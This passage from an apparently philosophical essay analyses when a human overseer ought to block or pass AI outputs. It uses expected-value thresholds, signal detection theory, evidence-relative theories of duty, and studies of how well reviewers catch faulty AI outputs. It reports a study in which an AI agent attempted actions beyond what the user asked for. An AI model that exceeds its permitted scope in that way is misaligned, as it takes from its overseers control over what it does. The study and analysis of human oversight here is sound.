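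| Output | Probability of harm | If L = 20 (threshold 4.8%) | If L = 100 (threshold 1.0%) | Value of L at which the choice makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output, without flags | 2.0% | Pass | Block | 49 |
| Flagged | 9.3% | Block | Block | 9.8 |
| Unflagged | 1.1% | Pass | Block | 88.2 |

When L is 20, she now has a duty to block the outputs she has flagged, but not the rest. Blocking them raises the value of the batch from 58 to 68.2, although one harmful output still gets through and more than nine in ten of the blocked outputs are harmless. When L is 100, she must still block everything, because even an unflagged output is slightly too risky.

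The flags change what she ought to do only if L is between 9.8 and 88.2. If L is below 9.8, she ought to pass even flagged outputs, even though that may seem callous. More than nine in ten flagged outputs are harmless, so stopping them would block an average of 9.8 useful outputs for each harmful one, and the harm prevented would be worth less than those outputs.

### Sensitivity and response bias

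Whether an overseer flags an output depends on how well she can tell harmful outputs from good ones and how readily she acts on a suspicion. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate the two. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. They call the first sensitivity and the second response bias, a person's tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. For unfairness, someone must also choose a standard of what is unfair before anyone can say whether an overseer has detected it.

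Both quantities come from two rates that anyone can observe. The hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that she flags. The usual formulas are

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where she draws the line between them. With a lower criterion, she needs less evidence to reject something. The overseer who flags half the harmful outputs and a tenth of the good ones has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.64. In the basic batch case d′ is 0, so moving her criterion changes how many outputs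 she blocks but doesn't help her choose which ones to block.

Accuracy scores mix the two quantities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI advice, which tends to measure people's performance and their agreement with the AI, and so can miss a change in how much evidence they demand. In the batch case, an overseer who passes everything makes the right call on 98 outputs out of 100, while one who blocks whatever she flags is right on only about 89. But if L is 20, the second overseer is doing the better job.

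The verdict that she must block everything when L is 100 also depends on the criterion, because it assumes that she is either suspicious of an output or not. If her suspicion comes in degrees, she can lower her criterion and flag more. Suppose that her evidence follows the bell curves that signal detection theory usually assumes, and that her sensitivity stays at 1.28. With the best criterion for L = 20, she flags about 48 per cent of the harmful outputs and 9 per cent of the good ones, which is almost exactly what she does already. With the best criterion for L = 100, she flags about 88 per cent of the harmful outputs and 47 per cent of the good ones. Only 0.4 per cent of the remaining outputs are harmful, and passing them is worth about 29, which is better than blocking everything.

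So an overseer should consider the stakes as well as whether an output seems harmful. When the stakes are high, she should block anything that seems even slightly odd, though she will then stop nearly half of the good outputs. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe overseers as accumulating evidence until it "warrants intervention", and interpreting it partly according to the consequences they expect from errors and interventions. An employer who rewards quick approval will lead overseers to require more evidence before they intervene, without making them any worse at telling harmful outputs from good ones.

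### How well people detect faulty outputs

Recent experiments give some idea of realistic hit rates. The closest to the example is *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which evaluates an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience each scored 12 videos on ten aspects of quality, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them that any scores had been changed.

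Participants disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 altered scores in the analysis and 10 per cent of the 80 correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, with hit rates of 29, 41 and 55 per cent for errors of two, three and four points. In the batch case, an overseer with the overall rates would face a probability of harm of 8.2 per cent for flagged outputs and 1.3 per cent for the rest. Like the imaginary overseer with a hit rate of one half, she ought to block only the outputs she flags if L is 20 and all outputs if L is 100. With false alarms at 10 per cent, she would need a hit rate above 56 per cent before she could pass the unflagged outputs at L = 100. Participants came close to that only for four-point errors.

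An overseer's suspicions would be right much less often in the batch case than participants' suspicions were in the comparison. About a quarter of the scores in the comparison were altered, so when participants disagreed with the AI, it was wrong about 59 per cent of the time. In the batch case, only 2 per cent of outputs are harmful, so an overseer with the same abilities would be right about 8 per cent of the time when she suspected one. Participants may also have been more alert than someone who rarely sees an error. One researcher, who took the AI's comments into account, decided which scores were correct, but Dong and colleagues obtained almost the same result with reference scores that the AI had not influenced.

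In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote code for them. The code was correct, contained a defect that made the automated checks fail, or contained a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some made only generic checks, some produced no evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

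These different problems correspond roughly to three conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A participant who runs only the tests that a defective program passes lacks the information. Telling her to pay more attention would not help, but telling her to run a different test might.

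Suppose that one of the two harmful outputs fails visibly and the other does not. The overseer blocks the first but cannot tell which of the remaining 99 outputs is the second. Each now has a probability of 1/99, or 1.01 per cent, of being harmful. At L = 100, that is still just above the threshold of 0.99 per cent, so she must block the rest. At L = 20, she ought to pass them. Feeling sure that she would have noticed a defect is no reason to do otherwise, because it would lead her to think the remaining outputs are safer than her evidence indicates.

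Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that once a system had shown it was doing a good job, they handed the work over to it and stopped thinking about it. In a batch with two harmful outputs, the chance that the first 25 are all good is 56 per cent, so a run of successes that long is weak evidence about the rest.

An overseer may also let through harmful outputs that she could have recognised. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an AI agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action separately, and an AI model reviewed the actions for another group. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or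 "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The group with standing rules blocked fewer of the seven excessive actions than the group that decided case by case, by 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The standing-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. At four rules each, the group had 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. They therefore blocked about 40 per cent, which implies that the case-by-case group blocked about 60 per cent.

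That difference would matter in the batch case. If she catches 40 per cent of the harmful outputs, 1.2 get through on average. At L = 100 their expected harm is 120, which is more than all 98 good outputs are worth, so she must block everything. If she catches 60 per cent, the expected harm falls to 80, and she could pass the outputs she had not flagged as long as she did not flag too many good ones. But over a third of the actions in the simulation were excessive, and a person may behave differently when such actions are rare.

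The standing rules also show how someone might fulfil a class-wide duty. A "never" rule blocks a whole class of actions, so the user does not have to recognise the harmful ones, whereas an "ask" rule requires the user to decide each case. In the simulation, both attempts to access private information were excessive, and a "never" rule would have stopped them without interfering with the task. Participants could not have known this beforehand, though, and a "never" rule for spending would also have blocked purchases they wanted.

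*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. An employer therefore cannot estimate an overseer's hit rate from how well she does the same task alone.

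Review sometimes works well. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts written by a language model found one that recorded procedures nobody had performed, including a splint. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced did not. An overseer who caught five in six harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones could pass the unflagged outputs even at L = 100, because only 0.4 per cent of them would be harmful. But one false entry reviewed by six physicians is far too little evidence to establish a detection rate.

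### Is expected value the right measure?

The threshold rule compares gains with losses, and some people will think this leaves out what matters most. An overseer who passes a batch knowing that two of its outputs will hurt someone seems to do wrong, however useful the rest are.

L can account for part of this objection. If an output reveals a medical record, L can include the wrong done to the patient as well as any damage that follows, as Zimmerman's broad sense of "best" allows. An absolute prohibition cannot be included in the same way, because it would make L infinite. The threshold would then be zero, and the overseer would have to block every output with any chance of being harmful, which in practice means all of them. The same prohibition would stop a human clerk from sending letters. Anyone who thinks an overseer may ever let an output through has to accept a finite L for at least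 some harms.

A narrower version of the objection, that no number of small conveniences adds up to a reason to let someone die, is harder to answer. Someone who accepts it can still use the threshold rule where the gains and harms are of comparable kinds, such as delays, corrections and modest sums of money. For deaths, she would need a different rule that specifies how small a chance of death can be ignored. Neither the threshold rule nor the objection provides that figure.

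The rule can also be too cautious, because it treats blocking as harmless. Blocking a good output may leave a patient without advice or a customer without a payment. If blocking a good output costs b, the overseer ought to block when

q > (1 + b)/(1 + b + L)

With L = 100 and b = 1, the threshold is 1.96 per cent, so she must still block everything, though the margin is narrow. With b = 2, the threshold is 2.9 per cent, and she ought to pass everything, because passing the batch still loses 102 while blocking it would now lose 196.

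### When the probability is unknown

Real overseers, unlike the one in the batch case, have to estimate q, usually from audits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary healthcare, reports fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent). If every such response counted as harmful, an overseer with L = 20 could pass every response, because the whole interval is below her threshold of 4.8 per cent. An overseer with L = 100 would have to block them all. The uncertainty about q would leave the verdict open only if L were between about 21 and 39.

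Even then the rule gives an answer if her evidence supports definite probabilities for the different values of q, because expected value depends only on the average value of q. If her evidence equally supports 1 per cent and 5 per cent, she should act as she would if q were 3 per cent. If her evidence does not support definite probabilities, the rule gives no answer. She could then use the highest value of q that she cannot exclude, which is cautious when blocking does little harm. An audit that finds no harmful outputs does not show that there are none. To be 95 per cent confident that q is below the threshold, she would need about 300 outputs in a row without a harmful one for L = 100, and about 60 for L = 20.

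How an overseer defines harm can matter more than how she estimates its frequency. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's outputs linked to its most serious alerts. The panel rated 11 as unsafe and inappropriate and another 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. So q is 1.1 per cent if only the first group counts as harmful and 4.2 per cent if both do. An overseer with L = 50, whose threshold is about 2 per cent, would pass everything using the first figure and block everything using the second. It would be better to give each group its own loss. If the loss is 50 for each of the worst outputs and 10 for each of the milder ones, the expected loss per output is 0.55 plus 0.31, or 0.86. The expected gain is slightly higher, at about 0.96, so she ought to pass them.

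### People who never accepted the risk

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose that each of the 100 outputs is a letter advising a different person about a refund, and that two of the letters are harmful. A recipient gains 1 from good advice and loses L, here 20, from harmful advice. Before anyone knows who will get the harmful letters, each person has an expected gain of 0.58. They could all reasonably agree to the scheme, and nobody's interests are sacrificed for the others'. The two who are harmed can still complain that they were never asked, but they were not treated as if their losses mattered less.

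Suppose the outputs are messages that an agent sends on behalf of the overseer's employer. The employer gains 98 and strangers lose 40, so the total is still 58. But each stranger faces a 2 per cent chance of losing 20 and stands to gain nothing, so this time they have no reason to agree. If the overseer counted only their interests, she would have to block everything whatever the value of L. That seems too strict, since people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive. One answer is that the employer could compensate the people who are harmed and still have 58 left, but this helps only if the employer actually pays and money can make up for the harm.

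Baum and colleagues add that people affected by an AI agent should be able to challenge what it did. For this, they need recognised standing to object and the resources to do so, as well as clear records. Baum and colleagues also think that an organisation that cannot properly oversee a high-risk system should put off using it. An overseer who can only pass or block outputs cannot provide compensation or a right to object. If strangers bear the risk and her employer offers them neither, she can know that passing everything has the best expected total and still have no justification she could give to the people it harms.

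## Which evidence fixes the duty

The threshold rule uses a probability of harm, and that probability depends on what counts as the overseer's evidence. Suppose the system in the batch case logs the documents it uses for each output. The logs for outputs 17 and 63 show that the system relied on a forged document, and the other 98 show nothing wrong. The overseer knows that the logs would reveal any harmful output, but she has not opened them. Prospectivists disagree about whether the unread logs are part of her evidence.

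The narrowest version counts only evidence possessed, meaning what she has already taken in. On that evidence, each output has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. A wider version also counts evidence available, meaning anything she could find out in time. This includes the logs, which single out outputs 17 and 63. An intermediate version counts evidence owed, meaning what she ought to have obtained by the time she decides. It includes the logs only if she ought to have read them.

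Suppose that passing a harmful output loses 100 and that reading the logs loses 0.3 per output, as the full check does. Reading them is then worth 68, compared with 0 for blocking everything, so she ought to read them. If the logs were so long that reading them lost 1 per output, she would end up with −2 and would do better not to read them. The table shows what each version requires of her if she has read nothing by the deadline.

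| Evidence that counts | Logs cost 0.3 per output | Logs cost 1 per output |
|---|---|---|
| Possessed | Block everything | Block everything |
| Available | Block only 17 and 63 | Block only 17 and 63 |
| Owed | Block only 17 and 63 | Block everything |

If the overseer's duty depends on all available evidence, she must block exactly 17 and 63 even when identifying them from the logs would take more resources than the knowledge is worth, which is an odd result. It is also odd that, if her duty depends only on the evidence she possesses, she can change it by leaving the logs closed when they are easy to check.

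Fassio, in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*, calls the narrowest views "actual perspectivism" and views that count more evidence "potential perspectivism". Errol Lord defends a potential view with the example of a man reading a magazine at breakfast. His wife tells him clearly that he must collect their son from school that day, but he doesn't take it in. In Lord's view, the man ought to collect his son, although nothing he believes suggests it. Lord counts what a person is in a position to know, roughly what she would learn by attending properly to the beliefs and experiences she already has. An alert on the overseer's screen that she fails to notice would therefore count, but a log she has never opened probably would not.

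Other philosophers define the relevant evidence differently. Zimmerman at first counted evidence that a person can and, in a non-moral sense, ought to use, but later narrowed this to evidence she has used. Mason defends a "moderately objective" prospectivism, on which the right act is the one that would make sense given reasonable beliefs and probability estimates. This is close to counting evidence owed. Judith Thomson's later view is much wider, since it requires only that some human being could have known what the person ought to do. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that this brings back the problem in Jackson's drug case. If the overseer learned that an engineer somewhere knew which two outputs were harmful, she would have to conclude that blocking everything was wrong, without knowing what to do instead.

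### The problem of advice

Thomson also gave an example that seems to favour objectivism, which Kiesewetter (2018) discusses as "Day's End" in *What kind of perspectivism?*. Billy comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this causes a small lightning flash in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson held that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch. T. M. Scanlon and others think it was permissible, since he could not have known what would happen.

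The example as it stands only illustrates the disagreement, but it becomes harder for prospectivists if we add someone who knows about the circuit and tells Billy, as he reaches for the switch, that he ought not to flip it. Her claim seems true when she makes it, even though Billy's evidence does not yet support it. Kiesewetter calls the general difficulty the problem of advice. The only good advice a better-informed adviser can give Jill is to prescribe the drug that will cure John, but if Jill's duties depend on her evidence, it seems false that she ought to prescribe it.

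An overseer could be in the same position. Suppose an engineer who has read the logs telephones her and says that she ought to block 17 and 63 and pass everything else, or her employer installs an inspection tool that flags those two outputs. She would naturally say that she ought to have been blocking those two all along. Objectivists can accept this remark as true. A prospectivist who counts only what the overseer knew before the call must say that her duty was to block everything, and that what the engineer first told her was false.

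Some prospectivists accept this and say that the duty changes when the evidence does. On this view, which goes back to Prichard and Ross, the engineer's new evidence makes it true that the overseer ought to block only 17 and 63. John Gibbons compares it to telling a driver "You want to go left at the light", which the speaker expects to become true once the driver has heard it. Kiesewetter thinks this concedes too much, because the overseer asked what she ought to do and the engineer seems to have answered her correctly, whereas the driver did not ask what he already wanted.

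Another reply is that the engineer means "ought" relative to his own evidence. That makes his statement true, but it also means that he and the overseer are talking about different things. If she says "I ought to block everything" and he answers "No, only 17 and 63", they appear to disagree, and she may then say that she was mistaken. Neither the disagreement nor her admission makes sense if they are using "ought" in different senses.

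### Evidence at the time of the act

Kiesewetter solves the problem by arguing that what someone ought to do at a given time depends on her evidence at that time, not on her evidence when someone makes the judgment. The engineer will have given the overseer his information by the time she has to press the buttons, so what the engineer says is literally true. Judgments about the past support this view, since information that turns up years later does not change what a person ought to have done. It would be surprising if judgments about the future worked differently.

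What the inspection tool reveals then depends on when it arrives. If it flags 17 and 63 before the overseer decides, it was already true that she ought to block them when the time came. If it arrives a week after she blocked the whole batch, it shows which choice would have been best, but not that she failed in her duty. If she then says "those were the ones I ought to have blocked", a prospectivist has to interpret this as a remark about the best outcome, so objectivists can explain it more simply.

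The view also implies that advice changes the overseer's duties only if it reaches her. If the engineer's call fails, she ought to block everything, although he knows that only two outputs are harmful. If she hears him but has good reason to think he is an impostor, she also ought to block everything. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to follow his advice, because the evidence is available to her and she is failing to use it. These verdicts seem right only if we remember that the question is what she should do, not what would be best.

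If an overseer's duty depends on the evidence she has when she must decide, it is also hard to see why gathering evidence should count as finding out what her duty is. Suppose she has until noon to decide and opens the logs at nine. She would say she is reading them to find out which outputs she ought to block. But she could leave the logs closed and still be sure of her duty at noon, which would be to block everything.

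Kiesewetter therefore revises the view. At any given time, what someone ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if, from that time on, she looked for evidence as she ought to. He calls this version dynamic because what she ought to do later can change as time passes. If reading the logs takes two hours, then at nine it is true that the overseer ought to block only 17 and 63 at noon. If she has not started by eleven, it is too late to finish reading by noon, and she now ought to block everything at noon.

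On the dynamic view, a person's duty does not depend on all the evidence she could obtain. Kiesewetter imagines that Jill's evidence supports searching the medical journals, where she will find nothing, while a former colleague has just discovered the answer. Jill could telephone the colleague but has no reason to. Her duty does not depend on what the colleague would have told her. The dynamic view therefore comes closest to counting the evidence a person ought to have, which is whatever her existing evidence supports looking for at each stage.

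The evidence-relative view must still explain how the engineer helps the overseer answer her question about what she ought to do by sharing what he knows, since "block everything" would have been a correct answer if he had kept quiet. Kiesewetter replies that people who deliberate want to protect what is valuable as well as reach a true conclusion about what they ought to do, and better information helps them protect it. He compares this with belief. Someone who has not seen how a coin landed ought not to believe that it landed heads, even if it did, though she aims at the truth. An objectivist can welcome the comparison, since it makes the best outcome the overseer's aim. But it also shows how an aim can depend on the facts while the duty of someone pursuing it depends on her evidence, and that is enough to answer the argument from advice.

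### How to formulate the view

Kiesewetter largely agrees with Zimmerman but thinks he states prospectivism badly, partly because of his account of advice. On Zimmerman's later account, someone who asks for advice with the question "What ought I to do?" is asking what she would be obligated to do later if she and her adviser both did what they ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter objects with a case he calls "Jackass", in which the adviser knows the answer but just shrugs. Suppose the engineer does this to the overseer. If he had done as he ought, he would have told her which two outputs to block, so on Zimmerman's account she can be certain that blocking everything is wrong. Yet a conscientious overseer would still block everything. Zimmerman uses this argument against objectivism, but here it also applies to his own account. Kiesewetter's repair is to ask only what she would be obligated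 to do if she herself did what she ought.

His other complaint concerns Zimmerman's use of value to distinguish prospectivism from objectivism. For Zimmerman, the two sides disagree about whether one ought to do what is prospectively or actually best in terms of "what matters morally". This can be whatever a theory takes to make acts right, so a theory that makes rightness depend on probable benefit can be restated as the view that probable benefit is what matters morally. The act with the greatest probable benefit is then actually best, and the theory counts as objectivist even though it makes duties depend on evidence. Zimmerman can avoid this by treating what matters morally as a value independent of rightness, but many Kantians deny that rightness depends on such a value.

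Kiesewetter proposes to use reasons instead. On this account, facts that count for or against an act affect a person's obligations only if they are available to her. The harmfulness of output 17 is not yet a reason for an overseer who hasn't looked at it, but its 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm is, because she knows about that chance. Objectivists, on this account, deny that reasons have to be available in this way.

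The difference matters if the overseer's instructions include a strict rule, such as never to release a medical record. An output either breaks the rule or does not, so it is hard to say which option is second best under the rule, and Zimmerman's argument needs a second-best option. The reasons version still applies, because the risk of releasing a record is a reason she has. But it doesn't determine how strong that reason is, so an overseer who wants a threshold still has to decide how much a breach matters.

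### Ten outputs out of a hundred

Fassio raises a separate objection to views on which a person's duty depends on more than the evidence they have. A person may be able to learn either of two facts but not both. In his main example, a doctor called Naoko has time to read only one of two test results. The first would support cure X, the second would support cure Y, and the two together would support cure Z. If Naoko's duty depends on the facts she is able to learn, it is unclear which cure she ought to prescribe.

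Suppose the 100 outputs come ten to a page and the overseer has time to check only one page, which she can choose. Passing a harmful output now loses 20, so passing an unchecked output is worth the risk. If she checks the page with outputs 11 to 20, she will learn that 17 is harmful, and she ought then to block 17 and pass everything else, including 63. If she checks the page with outputs 61 to 70, she will learn that 63 is harmful, and she ought then to block 63 and pass everything else, including 17. She can learn either fact but not both, and the two facts together would support blocking both outputs.

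Fassio considers five answers and rejects them all.

The potential perspectivist could say that the overseer ought to block both harmful outputs, because all the facts together support it. This fits the wording of the view, since each fact is available on its own. But nothing she could find out would lead her to block both, and the view was restricted to available facts to exclude duties like that. If she could choose any ten outputs instead of a page, 1 selection in 110 would include both harmful ones. She could then discover the duty, but only by luck, which is not much better.

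Saying that she has both duties doesn't help either, because she cannot both block 17 and pass it. Perspectivists usually deny that people can face such conflicts. This conflict would also be odd, because she could never become aware of it.

The facts on each page support one course of action and exclude the other, so neither page supports the more moderate answer that she may act on either fact. That answer is also too permissive, because it would let an overseer who had checked nothing block 17 and pass 63, although on what she knows, this block loses 0.58.

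Such cases clearly can occur. Overseers ordinarily have limited time and attention, and when a system produces a large output, one page in ten is a generous estimate of how much they can read.

The most promising answer, which Fassio credits to an anonymous reviewer, starts from what the person already knows. The overseer knows that an average page contains 0.2 harmful outputs, so checking one saves 4 on average. The check costs 3, at 0.3 per output, so she ought to check a page, and it does not matter which. Once she has checked one, she ought to act on what it shows together with the rest of her evidence. The facts on the pages she has not checked do not affect her duty.

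Fassio replies with a variant of Lord's breakfast case. In the overseer's version, an alert about output 17 appears on her screen, where she ought to be looking, but she fails to notice it. On the reviewer's proposal, the alert is a reason to block 17. She also knows that she has noticed no alert, which is a reason to pass 17. She cannot know both that there is an alert and that she doesn't know of it, because knowing the first would make the second false, so the conflict returns.

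This reply works only if the unnoticed alert counts as evidence when she decides what to do about output 17. A prospectivist can deny that it does, and say that the overseer breached a duty to watch the screen but that what she ought to do about output 17 is a separate matter, which depends on what she has taken in. On this view, Lord's father had a duty to listen but, having failed to, had no duty to collect his son, which many people will find hard to accept. Fassio adds that any such view makes a professional duty to know something depend on the person's awareness of that duty. That is also a drawback, though a small one for an overseer who knows what her job is.

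The objection does not affect objectivism, which places no limit on the facts that count. It also does not affect evidence-relative views that use only coherent probabilities on the evidence a person has, as the threshold rule does. Fassio grants that potential perspectivists could escape it by no longer requiring that duties be able to guide people, but that requirement was one of their main reasons for rejecting objectivism.

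### When there is a duty to look

If only possessed evidence counts, an overseer can still have a duty to get more. Let k be the price of checking one output, with q and L as in the threshold rule. If she checks an output, she passes it when it is good and blocks it when it is harmful, so on average she gets

1 − q − k

If she doesn't check it, the best she can get is 0 by blocking it or 1 − q(1 + L) by passing it. Checking is better than both when

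k < 1 − q and k < qL

In the batch case, q is 0.02. When L is 100, the limits are 0.98 and 2, so she ought to check everything if a check costs less than 0.98 per output. When L is 20, the limits are 0.98 and 0.40, so the check must cost less than 0.40 per output. The full check costs 0.3, so she has a duty to run it at either value of L.

The break-even price depends on what she would do without the check. At L = 20 she would pass everything, so the check is useful because it prevents harm, while at L = 100 she would block everything, so it is useful because it lets the 98 good outputs through. Once L reaches 49, raising it further doesn't make the check more valuable, because blocking everything already prevents the harm. If blocking a good output also causes a loss of 1, the break-even price at L = 100 rises to 1.96.

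These figures assume a check that covers the whole batch at once. An overseer who checks one output at a time and knows that exactly two are harmful can stop when she has found both, which takes about 67 checks on average. Checking would then be worth at least 1.45 per output at L = 100 and 0.59 at L = 20. Most real overseers don't know the exact number of harmful outputs, so they can't stop early.

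She may also be able to check selectively. If L = 20 and she flags half the harmful outputs and a tenth of the good ones, her break-even price for a check is 0.91 for a flagged output and 0.22 for an unflagged one. When a check costs 0.3, she ought to check the flagged outputs and pass the rest unchecked. The batch then has an expected value of 74.8, compared with 68 if she checks everything and 68.2 if she blocks whatever she flags.

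She can know about the duty to look before she looks, unlike a duty to block output 17. The duty to look depends on the odds, the stakes and the burden of looking, and she knows all of these in the batch case. It does not depend on which outputs are harmful or on what the logs contain. She knows that she has the duty, why she has it, and which act would fulfil it, so it satisfies Access on all three readings. She can also perform that act under the description in her instructions, because she can set out to "read the logs".

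Kiesewetter uses the same feature to answer a charge of infinite regress. If what the overseer ought to do depends on the evidence she ought to seek, then whether she ought to seek it might seem to depend on further evidence she ought to seek, and so on. But when the question is whether she ought to start looking now, she has no time to gather more evidence first, so the answer depends only on the evidence she has now.

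This has limits. Hughes's point about thresholds applies when the time needed to read the logs is very close to the most that reading them is worth. If the overseer doesn't know how long the logs take to read, she can open a few and estimate. If nothing suggests to her that the logs exist, she has no duty to read them, though she may well have a duty to ask what records the system keeps, since asking takes a minute.

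Objectivists have more trouble with the duty to look, because checking is not in fact the best option, but they do recognise duties of this kind. Kiesewetter's example is a journalist who ought to double-check a story before publishing it, though she might have no such duty if she were certain it was true. An objectivist could say that checking is likewise part of an overseer's job, whatever she finds. But this duty, like the duty not to be reckless, seems to have weight because she doesn't know the facts.

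An overseer who reaches the deadline without reading logs that take little effort to check has already breached her duty to look. Given what she knows by then, with L at 100, she ought to block the whole batch, but this leaves her employer with 0 when she could have secured 68.

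## Choosing a system that nobody can check

An overseer breaches a duty to look when she leaves useful logs unread, but not when there are no logs to read. Suppose the system's operator turns off the logging the evening before the batch because she suspects the logs would show outputs she would have to block, and she would rather not know. The next day, she cannot tell outputs 17 and 63 from the other 98. If a duty must be knowable, as Access holds, she seems to have escaped her duty to block those two by turning off the logging.

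Some months later she deletes the logging software and leaves, and a successor takes over. Nobody tells him that the system ever kept logs, and he cannot find out which outputs are harmful. His evidence about each output is no better than hers was, but he did nothing to cause his lack of evidence. A defender of Access has to explain why we judge them so differently.

### The burnt will

Sorensen argued against Access with an example like this. An heir worries that his parents' will requires him to give part of his inheritance to charity, so he burns the only copy without reading it. Access implies that he now has no duty to donate. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* quotes Sorensen's complaint that "simple incuriosity would considerably narrow one's obligations".

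Sider replies by separating three claims. He assumes that nothing except the will could give the heir a duty to donate.

(1) After burning the will, the heir has no duty to donate the money.

(2) Before burning it, he has no duty to donate the money.

(3) He has no duty to refrain from burning it.

Access implies that the heir has no duty to donate once the will is gone, and Sider accepts this. Nobody can then find out what the will said, and keeping the money no longer seems wrong. Access does not imply claims (2) and (3), which would be objectionable. Before the heir burns the will, he can read it, so he can know of any duty it creates. He can also know that he ought not to burn it.

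The operator's case works the same way. On the evening before the batch, she could have left the logs on and read them, so she had a duty not to turn them off and a duty to block 17 and 63 the next day. Once the logs are off, Access implies that she no longer has a duty to block those two in particular.

But she gains less from her ignorance than the heir does, because she still has a class-wide duty. If a harmful output loses 100, she must now block the whole batch. If it loses 20, she may pass everything, but the batch is then worth 58, and with the logs it would have been worth 68. So her ignorance frees her from having to block anything only when the risk was worth taking anyway.

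A defender of Access could avoid claim (1) by requiring only that a duty be knowable at some time. The heir would then still have to donate, because he could once have read the will. Sider advises against this change, citing a variant in which the heir reasonably decides to read the will tomorrow and an accident destroys it overnight. Similarly, an overseer who sensibly planned to read the logs in the afternoon might lose them in a power cut at noon. It would be harsh to say that she must still block exactly 17 and 63.

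### Escaping one duty after another

Sorensen answered that the heir could escape the duty not to burn the will by keeping himself ignorant of that duty too. The same argument can be applied to the operator.

(1) The operator has a duty only if she can know that she has it.

(2) So she can escape her duty to block 17 and 63 by switching off the logs, unless she also has a duty not to make that duty unknowable.

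(3) She has this further duty only if she can know of it, so she can escape it by making it unknowable as well.

(4) The same is true of any other duty we add to stop her.

For example, she might leave the company manual unopened because she suspects it forbids switching off the logs. She might then skip the training session where staff learn that they must read the manual.

Sider points out that each step describes a new case. If the operator knew that she ought to leave the logs on, she did wrong by switching them off. If she avoided knowing this by not opening the manual, she did wrong by not opening it. However many steps are added, she breached some earlier duty that she could have known about, so no case refutes Access. Sorensen thinks that by the tenth step the breach would be too obscure to explain why her behaviour seems so bad. Sider doubts that anyone could describe a case with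 ten steps.

Jan Willem Wieland later revived this puzzle, known as the Shirker Problem. In *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, Bruno (2024) reports Wieland's point that a shirker could escape all these duties at once, for instance by avoiding moral philosophy altogether. Similarly, the operator could skip every training course the company offers.

The series also seems to require infinitely many duties, and nobody can know infinitely many things. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* answers that a duty not to make another duty unknowable does not require anyone to learn anything new, so a person could have any number of such duties. It finds a different regress harder to dismiss. Whoever accuses a shirker has to prove that she had the duty, and the shirker can always demand proof of the next duty in the series.

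Wieland's solution is a pair of duties, one of which applies to itself. The operator's would be:

O1: She ought to block the harmful outputs.

O2: She ought to refrain from making or keeping O1 or O2 unknowable.

If she tries to escape O2 by making it unknowable, she breaches O2, so there is no need for a third duty. But this works only if she can know O2 in the first place. Wieland compares the situation to a court, where a judge who has instituted O2 can use it against a shirker even if nobody has yet convinced the shirker that it is a good law. Bruno replies that a principle is not justified merely because it would solve a philosophical problem. Even if it were justified, that would not make it knowable to someone who has never heard of it.

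The comparison with a court fits an employer better than it fits morality. An employer can make a rule that nobody may disable the logs or avoid learning of the rule, and read it to the operator on her first day so that she cannot later plead ignorance of it. But Bruno wants to explain why shirking is wrong when no employer has announced anything, and the employer's rule doesn't explain that.

The successor does not breach O2, because he has made nothing unknowable, but he would breach it if he could restore the logs and chose not to. Wieland also considered a stronger principle, that everyone should learn all her duties. The successor might breach this one by never asking what records the system used to keep. Bruno rejects it as far too demanding. It would also make people blameworthy for breaching a duty they could not know they had, which the discussion was meant to avoid.

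### Recklessness at the switch

Bruno's own solution starts from the shirker's motives. Terry follows a pop singer who has begun to campaign on moral issues. He unsubscribes from her channels because he doesn't want to learn that his habits are wrong, and hopes that not knowing will protect him from blame. The next day, she reveals that a brand of trainers uses child labour, and a week later he buys a pair. By then he has no reasonable way of finding out about the child labour.

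Bruno thinks Terry is still to blame and explains this by tracing, which bases blame for a later act on an earlier wrong that led to it. Tracing works only if the earlier act was itself blameworthy.

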